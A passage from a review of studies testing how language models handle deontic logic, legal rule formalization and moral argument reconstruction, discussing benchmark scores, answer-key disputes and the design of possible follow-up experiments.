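| Model | Instructions only | One example per pattern | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84% | 97% | 85% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 81% | 87% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79% | 94% | 81% |
| Phi-4 | 83% | 81% | 79% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% | 73% | 73% |

All five models are old by now, and nobody seems to have repeated the test on newer ones.

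Without examples, GPT-4o accepted only 34 of 60 inferences from "must" to "may". This inference is axiom D of KD, one of the least controversial principles in deontic logic. Yet GPT-4o accepted all 60 inferences from "not permitted" to "not obligatory", the contrapositive, which is logically equivalent in KD.

Some of these refusals are defensible because of how the problems are worded. Ozeki and colleagues expressed permission in five ways, including "you can choose to". In one problem, the premise is "You must take care of your health" and the hypothesis is "You can choose to take care of your health". When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, it answered that the hypothesis doesn't follow, because it makes taking care of your health optional.

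GPT-4o's answer is wrong for the KD formula but sensible for the English sentence. In KD, P A doesn't settle whether you may also refrain from A. But "you can choose to" normally means that you may do something and may also refrain from it, or P A ∧ P¬A, and P¬A contradicts O A.

The reversed inference doesn't have this problem, because making the sentence negative removes the suggestion of a free choice. "You can't choose to lie in court" means that lying is forbidden. Someone who understood English perfectly could therefore give the same two answers as GPT-4o.

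This may not explain all 26 refusals. If the five phrases were equally common, only about 12 of the 60 problems would contain "can choose to". "You are allowed to" can also suggest that something is optional, but less strongly. Ozeki and colleagues don't break down the errors by phrase. Repeating the problems with "it is not forbidden to", which hardly suggests a choice, would show how much of the failure comes from the wording.

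### When the expected answer isn't the logical one

For three of the 11 patterns, those for Ross's paradox and free choice permission, Ozeki and colleagues' answer key follows ordinary intuition instead of KD. The last column shows how often GPT-4o agreed with the key when given no examples.

| Inference | In KD | In the answer key | GPT-4o agreed with the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You may do A or B", so "you may do A" | Invalid | Valid | 54 of 60 |
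| "You may do A", so "you may do A or B" | Valid | Invalid | 34 of 60 |
| "You must do A", so "you must do A or B" | Valid | Invalid | 16 of 40 |

(The paper's detailed results appear to swap the columns for the two "may" patterns. The figures here follow its discussion and its worked example.)

GPT-4o's answers matched intuition on free choice, were split on adding an alternative to a permission, and tended to match KD on Ross's paradox. If the answer key had followed KD throughout, GPT-4o would have scored 77% overall instead of 84%.

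Llama 3.3 70B accepted all 60 inferences in both "may" patterns. Together, the patterns imply that if anything is permissible, everything is, as in the example of the tea and the burning café. KD avoids this by rejecting one pattern, and the intuitive reading by rejecting the other. Llama's answers fit neither account of "may", even though each inference can look reasonable by itself.

One of the examples in the prompt shows that "it is obligatory to mail a letter or to burn it" doesn't follow from "it is obligatory to mail a letter". With one example for each pattern, GPT-4o matched the answer key on all 160 problems in the table. These include 56 of the 82 additional problems it got right, so much of the improvement from 84% to 97% may come from learning which answers the test marks as correct.

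### Sensible, nonsensical and absurd duties

Ozeki and colleagues also varied the content of the sentences. Some were sensible, some used made-up words, and some clashed with common sense, such as "It is not obligatory to care for your children." Without examples, GPT-4o scored 94% on sensible sentences, 87% on nonsense and 72% on the ones that clashed with common sense. All five models did best on sensible content. (The paper presents Phi-4 as an exception, but its detailed results show that two of Phi-4's scores have changed places.)

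These three sets of problems aren't quite comparable, because the sensible set has no problems about Ross's paradox. Without that pattern, GPT-4o scores 94%, 90.5% and 77%. If we also leave out the two free choice patterns, where the right answer depends on which theory we accept, it scores 96%, 89% and 86%. Leaving out both kinds of problem reduces the gap between sensible and absurd content from 22 points to 10.

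Much of the remaining gap comes from the inference from "you are not permitted to do A" to "it is obligatory not to do A". GPT-4o accepted this inference in all 20 sensible problems, 14 of 20 nonsense problems and 9 of 20 absurd ones. It did worse with step-by-step reasoning, accepting the inference in 12 of the sensible problems, 7 of the nonsense ones and none of the absurd ones. So a model that writes out its reasoning doesn't necessarily follow the logic more closely.

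### Reading "must" as a duty

In *Deontological Keyword Bias*, Park, Lee and Choi (2025) tested whether words such as "must" and "should" lead models to identify duties where there are none. They gave models 445 sentences from each of several datasets, with and without these words, and asked whether each sentence was "deontic". One dataset contains duties that come with a role, such as a father keeping his children's emergency contacts up to date. Another contains everyday statements that the researchers treated as involving no duty.

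| Sentences | GPT-4o, without the words | GPT-4o, with the words | GPT-4o, with negated words such as "must not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties | 6% | 99% | 89% |
| Everyday statements | 2% | 98% | 98% |

People respond to these words too, but less strongly. On a scale from 0 (no obligation) to 5 (a clear obligation), the words raised people's average rating of everyday statements from 1.90 to 3.33, while GPT-4o's rose from 0.10 to 4.90.

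Asking whether a sentence is "deontic" probably exaggerates the effect of "must", because the term can describe a sentence's wording. A linguist might well apply it to "a picnic list should include sandwiches". When Park and colleagues asked instead whether a sentence "mandates compliance in all cases", GPT-4o and two other models answered no for nearly all the everyday statements, with or without "must". Other models still answered yes more often when the sentence included it.

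Park and colleagues then wrote 110 scenarios in which somebody has an obligation but can't fulfil it, and asked models whether the person still had to comply. Adding "must" or "should" changed the answers only a little, and not always in the same direction. These words seem to influence how a model labels a sentence more than what it infers from the situation.

Labelling matters for translation, however, because the translator has to decide which sentences get the operator O. For the confused patient, GPT-4o didn't use O for the reasons in KD, as a keyword bias would predict, since "is a reason to" contains no word like "must". But it did use O for them in DDL_CJ, so keywords can't be the whole explanation. (When they write, models use "should" and "have to" less often than people do, according to Hart, Allred and colleagues (2026), in *The Deontic Gap*.)

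### Which cards would show that somebody broke the rule?

In Wason's selection task, a standard psychology experiment, you see four cards and a rule, and choose which cards to turn over to check the rule. Suppose the rule is "If a card has an odd number on one side, then the other side has an uppercase letter", and two of the cards show 7 and d. The correct choice is exactly those two, because only an odd number with a lowercase letter would break the rule. Fewer than 10% of people get this right. People do much better with rules like "If blood is spilled, the nurse must wear gloves", where the cards to check are "blood" and "no gloves".

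Abe, Ozeki and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave nine models 80 problems with rules about duties and 80 with rules about arbitrary symbols. An answer counted as correct only if the model chose both of the right cards and no others. Without examples, the scores were:

| Model | Duties | Arbitrary symbols |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 100% | 70% |
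| Qwen 3 32B | 99% | 60% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 98% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 78% | 39% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 68% | 40% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 59% | 29% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 36% | 21% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18% | 13% |

With every type of prompt, every model did better on rules about duties than on the other rules, by between 5 and 45 points. The rules about duties contain the word "must", but they also describe people doing familiar things, while the other rules pair features at random. To find out whether "must" itself helps, we would need familiar rules without it, such as "If blood is spilled, the nurse wears gloves", and random pairings with it, such as "If a card has an odd number, it must have an uppercase letter".

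The researchers asked the models which cards to turn over to verify that the rule "holds true". Taken literally, this is an odd question about a duty, because a nurse who doesn't wear gloves breaks the rule without making it false that nurses must wear them. The best models answered as if the question were about violations, which is surely what the researchers meant. Their high scores therefore depend partly on interpreting the question in light of what people normally want to check about a duty.

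Abe and colleagues also added "not" to the rules to study matching bias, the tendency to pick the cards a rule mentions and ignore any negation. If a visitor must not enter the room, the card showing a violation is "visitor enters", which matches the rule's words. If the visitor *must* enter, the violation is staying out, which the rule doesn't mention. On rules that state duties, gpt-oss-20b chose the violation card 92.5% of the time when it matched the rule's words and 47.5% when it didn't. gpt-oss-120b and both Qwen models chose it 100% of the time in both cases.

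The dataset leaves out permissions. A visitor who stays out doesn't break the rule "If the lamp is on, the visitor is allowed to enter", so there would be no card to turn over. The results therefore don't show whether these models would distinguish a permission from a duty.

### Unfamiliar words, false premises and rewritten rules

Ten language models did about as well on first-order logic problems written with invented words as on the same kinds of problems in ordinary English, which suggests that they don't rely on the meaning of every word. *LogicSkills* (Rabern, Mondorf and Plank, 2026) tested them in English and in a nonsense vocabulary borrowed from Lewis Carroll, with sentences such as "All raths are uffish". When the models had to pick the conclusions that follow from a set of premises, they averaged 83.0% in English and 84.4% in nonsense. When they had to translate sentences into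 formulas, they averaged 70.7% in English and 69.2% in nonsense.

So the models could follow the logical structure without knowing what a rath is. But "all", "if" and "not" kept their usual meanings, and there were no words for obligation or permission.

LogicSkills also shows that a model can be much better at one logical skill than another. GPT-4o scored 86% on picking conclusions and 73% on translation, but only 10% on countermodels, where it had to describe a situation that makes the premises true and the conclusion false. OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length, scored at least 94% on every skill. Training a model to write formulas for a prover may also do little to improve its judgment of what follows from them. When Rabern and colleagues trained a small Llama model on 100,000 translations, its translation score rose from 8% to 95%, but its score for picking conclusions rose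 only from 37% to 40%.

Models have more trouble with false premises than with invented words. For example, "all felines are cats" and "all cats are Siamese" validly imply that all felines are Siamese, but the premises and the conclusion are false. *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on six datasets, with prompts that told them to reason only from the premises. Average accuracy was 72% when the conclusion agreed with known facts and 58% when it conflicted with them.

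This gap varied with the form of the argument, but longer chains of reasoning didn't widen it. It was small for modus ponens, the step from "if A then B" and "A" to "B", and about 32 points for the step from "A or B" and "not A" to "B".

The gap fell from 14 points to 7 when the model was asked first whether the conclusion was believable and then, in a separate prompt, whether it followed from the premises. Asking both questions in one prompt didn't help. Separate prompts may be worth trying with moral arguments, where a model could reject a valid inference because the conclusion is offensive.

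*When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't* (Liu, Dong et al., 2026) kept the facts and the question the same and rewrote only the rules, in ways that wouldn't change a prover's conclusion. For example, "if Carlos is good at soccer, he joins the club" might become "Carlos isn't good at soccer, or he joins the club". Other rewrites used double negations and De Morgan's laws, which turn "not both A and B" into "not A or not B".

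o3, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-Next-80B changed between 21.1% and 37.5% of their answers after the problems were rewritten, about 20 points more than when the researchers reran the original problems. Accuracy fell by up to 20 points.

The rewritten rules may be harder to read, but a comparison by Liu and colleagues suggests that o3 was sensitive to form even between versions of similar difficulty. Between two rewritten versions of the same problems, 12.5% of o3's answers went from right to wrong and 10.8% went from wrong to right. If one version were simply harder, most changes should go in one direction.

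This is one of the better arguments for using a prover. Once the premises are formulas, replacing them with equivalent formulas can't change what follows from them, although the prover might take longer to find a proof. The translation can still be wrong, and a model that treats equivalent sentences differently may also translate them differently.

### Giving an operator a new meaning

These tests change the content words, the facts or the form of the sentences. To find out whether a model can use the obligation operator to reason about moral reasons, we would need to change the operator's meaning and see whether the model's inferences change too. We found no such test among arXiv preprints, which is only weak evidence that none exists.

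It wouldn't be difficult to build a test that defines "A is glim" as "there is a reason to do A" and explains that two opposite acts can both be glim. The model would then have to say whether "staying isn't glim" follows from "leaving is glim". It doesn't, because you can have a reason to leave and a reason to stay. In KD, however, "staying isn't obligatory" does follow from "leaving is obligatory".

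The same problems could then replace "glim" with "obligatory" and keep the definition. If a model did well with "glim" and badly with "obligatory", the word's usual meaning would be interfering with its reasoning. If it did badly with both, it might not understand reasons or might be unable to apply a new definition. None of the tests above includes facts that outweigh or undercut a reason, so further problems could add them.

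### What explains the errors?

Ozeki and colleagues' data can separate the effects of content from those of unfamiliarity. One pattern in the problems about certainty and possibility goes from "it is not possible that A" to "it is not certain that A". GPT-4o accepted this inference in all 20 sensible problems and 19 of 20 nonsense ones, but in only 6 of 20 that clashed with common sense. Three of the other four models did about as badly on the problems that clashed with common sense. These models could evidently handle the pattern and unfamiliar words, so the likely cause is the conflict with what they knew. The results with raths and Siamese cats suggest the same.

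The meaning of words like "must" matters too, but this is harder to see in the overall scores. Ozeki and colleagues report that, without examples, models found obligation and permission harder than certainty and possibility in the one-premise task. But the three disputed patterns appear only in the problems about obligation and permission. On the eight patterns that both sets share, most of the difference disappears:

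| Model | Obligation and permission | Certainty and possibility |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 94% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 87% | 85% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92% | 92% |
| Phi-4 | 83% | 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 76% |

Results still differ a great deal between individual inference patterns. GPT-4o accepted 57% of the inferences from "must" to "may" and 92% of those from "certain" to "possible", although the formulas have the same shape. A model that relied only on the shape would have accepted both at about the same rate. The most likely cause of the gap is that "may" suggests a free choice, unlike "possible", but the two sets also differ in content, which could also explain it.

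Negation alone only partly explains the models' errors. Six of the 11 one-premise patterns about obligation and permission contain "not", and GPT-4o made no mistakes in four of them when given no examples. In the two-premise problems, it did worse on modus tollens, which involves negation, than on modus ponens, where it scored 100% on duties. But its worst result on modus tollens may not be a failure. It accepted only 37% of arguments of the form "If A is B, it is certain that A is C. It is not certain that A is C. So A is not B." The answer key counts these as valid, but the human judgments Holliday and colleagues used for comparison show that people tend to reject the argument about Fido, which has the same form. The clearest evidence that models overlook "not" comes from the card task, where the strongest models didn't overlook it on duties.

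The models had probably already learned the relevant rules. When Liu and colleagues put the rules for rewriting sentences into the prompt, with explanations and formulas, Gemini's accuracy on the rewritten problems went from 67.7% to 70.4%, and Qwen's from 66.9% to 66.1%. In Ozeki and colleagues' test, examples helped GPT-4o much more, but they also showed it which reading of a disputed sentence to choose. Neither result shows how well a model would follow a rule it hadn't seen before, because all of these rules are in ordinary logic textbooks.

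## Two comparisons: formalizing statutes, and reconstructing moral arguments in plain English

When a model fails to formalize a moral argument, the cause may be the formal language, the moral subject or both. The bioethics cases in BENR can't show which, because each combined a moral argument with a formal language. Studies of legal rules also use a formal language, but they apply it to rules that somebody has already written down. Studies of moral arguments in plain English don't require translation into a formal language.

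### Taxes, baggage, immigration and evictions

*DEONTICBENCH* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) contains 6,232 tasks. Each gives the model the relevant rules, a question, and usually the facts of a case.

| Area | Tasks | Hard subset | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal tax, amounts | 100 | 35 | How much tax does a widow with a son and six farm workers owe? ($68,844) |
| Federal tax, yes or no | 276 | 30 | Does a section on dependents apply to Bob? (Yes) |
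| Airline baggage | 300 | 80 | What does a business-class passenger with four checked bags pay in total? ($1,166) |
| Immigration appeals | 242 | 28 | Should the appeals office accept an appeal about a bond? (No) |
| State housing law | 5,314 | 78 | Are eviction cases in Michigan first heard in municipal court? (Yes) |

The model either answers directly or translates the rules and facts into Prolog, a programming language whose programs consist of facts and if-then rules. Another program then runs the translation. Some of the Prolog prompts include worked examples.

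Prolog has no obligation operator, so these translations are closer to FOL than to KD or DDL_CJ. But it does have a simple way to express exceptions. This is a shortened version of a rule from one of the tax cases:

```
dependent(C) :- qualifying_child(C), \+ joint_return(C).
```

It means that C is a dependent if C is a qualifying child and the program can't prove that C filed a joint tax return. If we add the fact that C filed one, the conclusion no longer follows. The joint return works much like an undercut.

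Dou and colleagues report scores for eight 2025 models on the hard subsets. The table gives the lowest and highest score in each area.

| Area | Direct answer | Prolog | Prolog with examples | Models that did best with direct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax, amounts | 8–41 | 1–44 | 1–33 | 3 of 8 |
| Tax, yes or no | 26–70 | 16–53 | 24–49 | 7 of 8 |
| Baggage | 1–38 | 0–40 | 23–91 | 0 of 8 |
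| Immigration | 7–72 | 33–66 | 24–63 | 6 of 8 |
| Housing | 17–32 | 33–46 | 37–47 | 0 of 8 |

Scores for amounts are percentages of correct answers. In the other areas, scores weight both possible answers equally, and random guessing would score about 50 if the two were equally common.

Prolog helped in some areas and hurt in others. Its best results were on the airline baggage cases, but only when the prompt included worked examples. Without them, seven of the eight models did worse in Prolog than when they answered directly. The airline's rules are the same in every case, so a worked example contains code for them that the model can reuse. The direct prompts had no worked examples, so the gain may come from the examples rather than from Prolog.

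The choice of hard tasks, however, puts Prolog at a disadvantage. The researchers had three models write two Prolog programs each for every task, and considered a task potentially hard if any of the six programs failed. They didn't use failures of direct answers to select tasks. The subsets are also small, and the 95% intervals often extend 15 points or more in each direction.

On the housing questions, direct answers did much worse than guessing. The models may have consistently read some questions differently from the people who wrote the answer key. In the Michigan example, the statutes give both district and municipal courts jurisdiction over evictions, and allow a case to start in a municipal court where the district court doesn't operate. "Yes" is right for some cities, but a careful reader could easily answer "no" for the state as a whole.

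### Finding the rule, encoding it and applying it

To find out what went wrong, Dou and colleagues examined the hard tasks that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 failed on every attempt. These are the errors in the Prolog programs the models wrote without worked examples:

| Area | Wrong rule | Wrong facts | Wrong calculation | Programming bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax, amounts | 35% | 52% | 13% | – |
| Tax, yes or no | 47% | 42% | 12% | – |
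| Baggage | 12% | 6% | 75% | 7% |
| Immigration | 77% | – | – | 23% |
| Housing | 94% | – | – | 7% |

In housing and immigration, the models mostly chose the wrong rule or misread its conditions. In tax, they often had the right rule but encoded the facts incorrectly, for example by giving somebody the wrong filing status.

Prolog applied the rules, so none of these errors arose at that step. Even a "wrong calculation" means that the model gave Prolog the wrong sum to work out. A model that answers directly has to apply the rules itself, but the paper has no similar breakdown of errors in direct answers.

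A program can also reach the right answer without containing the legal reasoning. In one immigration case, someone had posted a bond guaranteeing that a foreign national would appear when the authorities asked, but the foreign national didn't. On appeal, the person who posted the bond argued that the notice to appear in court was invalid because it gave no time or place. The argument concerns an undercut, since an invalid notice would supposedly cancel the duty.

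The benchmark's reference program dismisses the appeal. One of its rules is that if the notice lacked a time or place and the person makes this argument, the defect is no defence. Nothing in the law quoted with the case supports this rule, which assumes the answer to the disputed question. Dou and colleagues kept programs that ran properly and whose output matched the known outcome, and had people check a sample. GPT-4o similarly assumed the answer in the case of the confused patient when it added the rule that treatment is obligatory if the refusal isn't autonomous.

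### Letting the model search the rules

If models fail because they overlook the relevant rule, letting them search for it should help. In *DAR*, Dou, Jurayj and colleagues (2026) put the rules in a file that the model could search with ordinary command-line tools, and the model could also run Python code. In one setup, GPT-5.2 improved from 30% to 60% on the hard tax amounts and from 3% to 36% on baggage.

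Some of this gain probably came from Python. The yes-or-no tax tasks use the same statutes but need less arithmetic, and GPT-5.2's score on them went from 60 to 57. However, Kimi K2 improved from 68 to 89 and Qwen3.5-397B from 78 to 91, so searching may help some models find rules, though it is hard to be sure with only 30 tasks.

Dou and colleagues conclude that the tools help the strongest proprietary models and harm open ones, but their detailed results are more mixed. The open model Qwen3.5-397B improved from 53% to 77% on tax amounts. Open models also reached the ten-minute time limit in 25% of trials with this setup, compared with 2% for proprietary models, so some of their failures may reflect slowness more than bad reasoning.

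Other details of the setup can matter as much as the choice between Prolog and English. GPT-5.1 scored 54% on tax amounts in this study when it answered directly, but only 16% in the earlier one.

### Translating a telecommunications code into a deontic logic

Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025), in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, had models translate part of an Australian telecommunications code into a logic with an obligation operator, which neither of the studies above used. Each rule in defeasible deontic logic has conditions and a conclusion, which can carry a label for obligation, permission or prohibition. When two rules conflict, a superiority relation determines which one prevails. This makes the logic more like Horty's default rules than like KD.

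For example, a phone company must not close a customer's complaint, but it may do so if the customer consents:

```
complaint(X) => [O] -closeComplaint(X)
complaint(X), consentConsumer(X) => [P] closeComplaint(X)
```

The models had little difficulty with the deontic labels. In response to one early prompt, a model wrote a permission as an obligation, but every label was correct in the experiments that Horner and colleagues compared with an expert translation.

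The models had more trouble with the conditions. With the basic prompt, four models each wrote 39 to 44 rules whose conclusions matched one of the 52 expert rules. The conditions didn't match in 18–26% of these rules, depending on the model.

The models also used different names for the same thing, such as `resolveIn15Days` and `resolvedBy15Days`. One clause lets the company close a complaint if the company has complied with certain other clauses. The models gave this compliance a name that no other rule used, so the clause could never take effect.

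But a difference from the expert translation isn't necessarily a mistake. Horner and colleagues cite an experiment in which three experienced people translated the same parts of Australian copyright law. Working independently, they agreed on the meaning of only about 3% of their rules. After settling on a shared list of terms, they agreed on 26–53%.

The study also left out the superiority relation, because it rarely mattered in this part of the code. The models could therefore label obligations and permissions correctly without having to decide which of two rules prevails. Formalizing moral reasons would require the relation. Without it, the two complaint rules conflict whenever the customer consents, and the logic can't prove either conclusion.

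### Reconstructing moral arguments in plain English

Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, gave twelve models arguments based on the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy articles about consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics. "Forward" questions give the model the premises and require it to recover the conclusion, and "backward" questions do the reverse. The model normally gets the original passage too.

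One argument involves a machine that would give you as much pleasure as possible but cut you off from reality. If pleasure and pain were all that mattered, refusing the machine would be irrational. But it isn't irrational, because friendship and knowledge are valuable in themselves. The conclusion to recover is that pleasure isn't the only thing with intrinsic value.

Another model compares each answer with a reference answer and calculates an F1 score. This combines precision, the share of the model's claims that are correct, with recall, the share of the reference claims that it found:

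F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A model that lists four conclusions, one of them correct, has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.25 and an F1 of 0.4.

The twelve models averaged between 0.39 and 0.51. All of them did better on backward questions, by about 0.08 on average. But when Kierans and colleagues read one model's written reasoning, they found that the model lost many points because of how it presented its answers. It often listed several conclusions when the reference had only one. It also split combined claims, so that "deception and breaking promises are wrong" became two separate answers. The judging model could then fail to match either half to the reference and give a score of 0.

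Three follow-up experiments with five newer models tested the effect of the task's design:

- **Output format.** Four models scored 0.46–0.52 on backward questions at first, and 0.60–0.68 when the prompt stated how many premises to find. Asking for a single conclusion on forward questions raised GPT-5.1 to 0.67 but lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro to 0.20.
- **No passage.** Removing the original passage from forward questions did little harm and often helped. In one version of the task, GPT-5.1 went from 0.54 to 0.68.
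- **An explanation of what an argument is.** In the same version, this raised three models' scores by 0.07–0.11 but made no difference to Gemini.

Each of the five models scored 0.65–0.68 with its best prompt. These scores are optimistic because the researchers picked the prompts after seeing the results. With one improved prompt for every model, the average rose from 0.51 to 0.58.

Format clearly matters, but the number of premises is also a clue to the argument's content, so format can't account for the whole gain from stating that number. In the results without the passage, a model might have remembered the conclusion instead of working it out, because these arguments are well known.

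A high score doesn't require a valid argument either. One reference argument has the premise that causing something intrinsically bad is wrong "in the absence of overriding defeating factors". Its conclusion is that deception and breaking promises are wrong even when they cause no pain. The conclusion leaves out the exception, so a prover would reject a faithful translation of the argument. A model that kept the exception would produce a better argument than the reference, since a lie told to save a life may not be wrong.

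The evaluation also has no human scores for comparison, and the judging model agreed only moderately with the person who checked it.

### Identifying considerations and weighing them

*MoReBench* (2025) looks at the steps of moral reasoning separately. Fifty-three people with expertise in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 scenarios, such as whether to force yourself to eat an unappealing meal that a friend has made. A language model then judged which criteria 14 models met in their written reasoning on 500 of the scenarios. On average, the models satisfied:

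- 53% of the criteria for identifying relevant considerations
- 54% for reasoning clearly
- 48% for explaining how the considerations interact, including trade-offs
- 50% for giving helpful guidance
- 81% for avoiding harmful advice

(The paper's text gives 41.5% for the third category, but its detailed results average 47.9%.)

The third category, which is the closest to weighing reasons against each other, has the lowest average, but the average for identifying the considerations is only slightly higher. The figure for harmful advice isn't quite comparable, because a model can meet such a criterion by leaving something out.

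These percentages probably understate what the models can do. Longer reasoning has more chances to meet a criterion, and only a summary of the reasoning was available for some proprietary models. Experts who tried to write high-quality reasoning of about 500 words averaged 0.53–0.55 out of a possible 1 on the benchmark's overall score.

In a separate test, the models had to reason within a named ethical theory. They averaged 66% for Kantian deontology, 65% for Bentham's utilitarianism, 58% for Aristotelian virtue ethics and 57% for David Gauthier's contractarianism, which bases morality on agreements between self-interested people. Each theory had only 30 scenarios, each with its own criteria, so some theories may have had easier scenarios or less demanding criteria.

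### Do models represent rules and consequences separately?

A model could produce the right words about duties and outcomes without treating them as different kinds of consideration. In *Rule vs. Consequence*, Shi (2026) looked for this distinction in the internal activations of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each question asked whether an action was acceptable given either a social rule or the action's effects on people. In each model, one direction in the activations tracked whether the question mentioned a rule or consequences, and a nearly independent direction tracked whether the action was acceptable.

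Adding the first direction to a model's activations also changed its answers. On ten questions about rules where the rule and the consequences favoured opposite answers, correct answers rose from four to seven. On the ten matching questions about consequences, they stayed at eight. Ten questions of each kind are too few to establish much.

The first direction may mostly track wording. On 32 questions with new phrasings, a classifier based on the activations identified the type of question 59% of the time, which isn't clearly better than guessing. A simple keyword search got 75%. So Shi claims only that the models are sensitive to how a question is framed, not that they have internalized two styles of moral reasoning. The study also didn't test whether a model keeps track of a reason after something has outweighed or undercut it.

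### Where the difficulty seems to lie

Models also make many mistakes when they formalize statutes, so the moral subject can't be the only source of difficulty. The formal language probably isn't the only source either, because models miss relevant considerations when they reason about morality in English. The second point is less certain, since format and judging account for some of the low scores.

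In both kinds of study, models have trouble working out which considerations apply and under what conditions. Models labelled obligations in the telecommunications code almost perfectly but often got the conditions wrong. GPT-4o made the same kind of mistake when it left the exception out of its formula for the confused patient's refusal.

Formal languages add difficulties, such as the need for names to match across rules. Moral arguments add the difficulty that exceptions to moral principles are often unwritten. A statute may state that filing a joint tax return stops a person from being a dependent, but someone translating a moral argument has to know or infer that a refusal doesn't count if the person refusing is confused.

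We can't measure these effects by comparing scores across the studies, because they used different models, tasks and measures. Measuring them would require an experiment that gives the same models the same moral cases with and without a formal language. Dou and colleagues made a similar comparison for legal rules, but none of the studies reviewed here made one for moral reasons.

Such an experiment could use several versions of each case. For the patient, these might be a confused refusal of a life-saving treatment, a competent refusal of the same treatment, and a confused refusal of a useless one. The model would say in each version what the doctor ought to do and whether the refusal still counts as a reason. It would do this under three conditions:

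1. It answers in English.
2. It translates the case into formulas, and a prover derives the answers.
3. It receives a correct translation written by a person and works out what follows.

If a model did well in English but badly when it had to write the formulas, translation would be the likely problem. If it did badly in English but well when given the correct translation, it would be able to follow the logic but have trouble working out which reasons apply. To make the comparison fair, the researchers would need to allow the same number of attempts and worked examples in the first two conditions, and choose the cases before seeing which condition the models do worst in.
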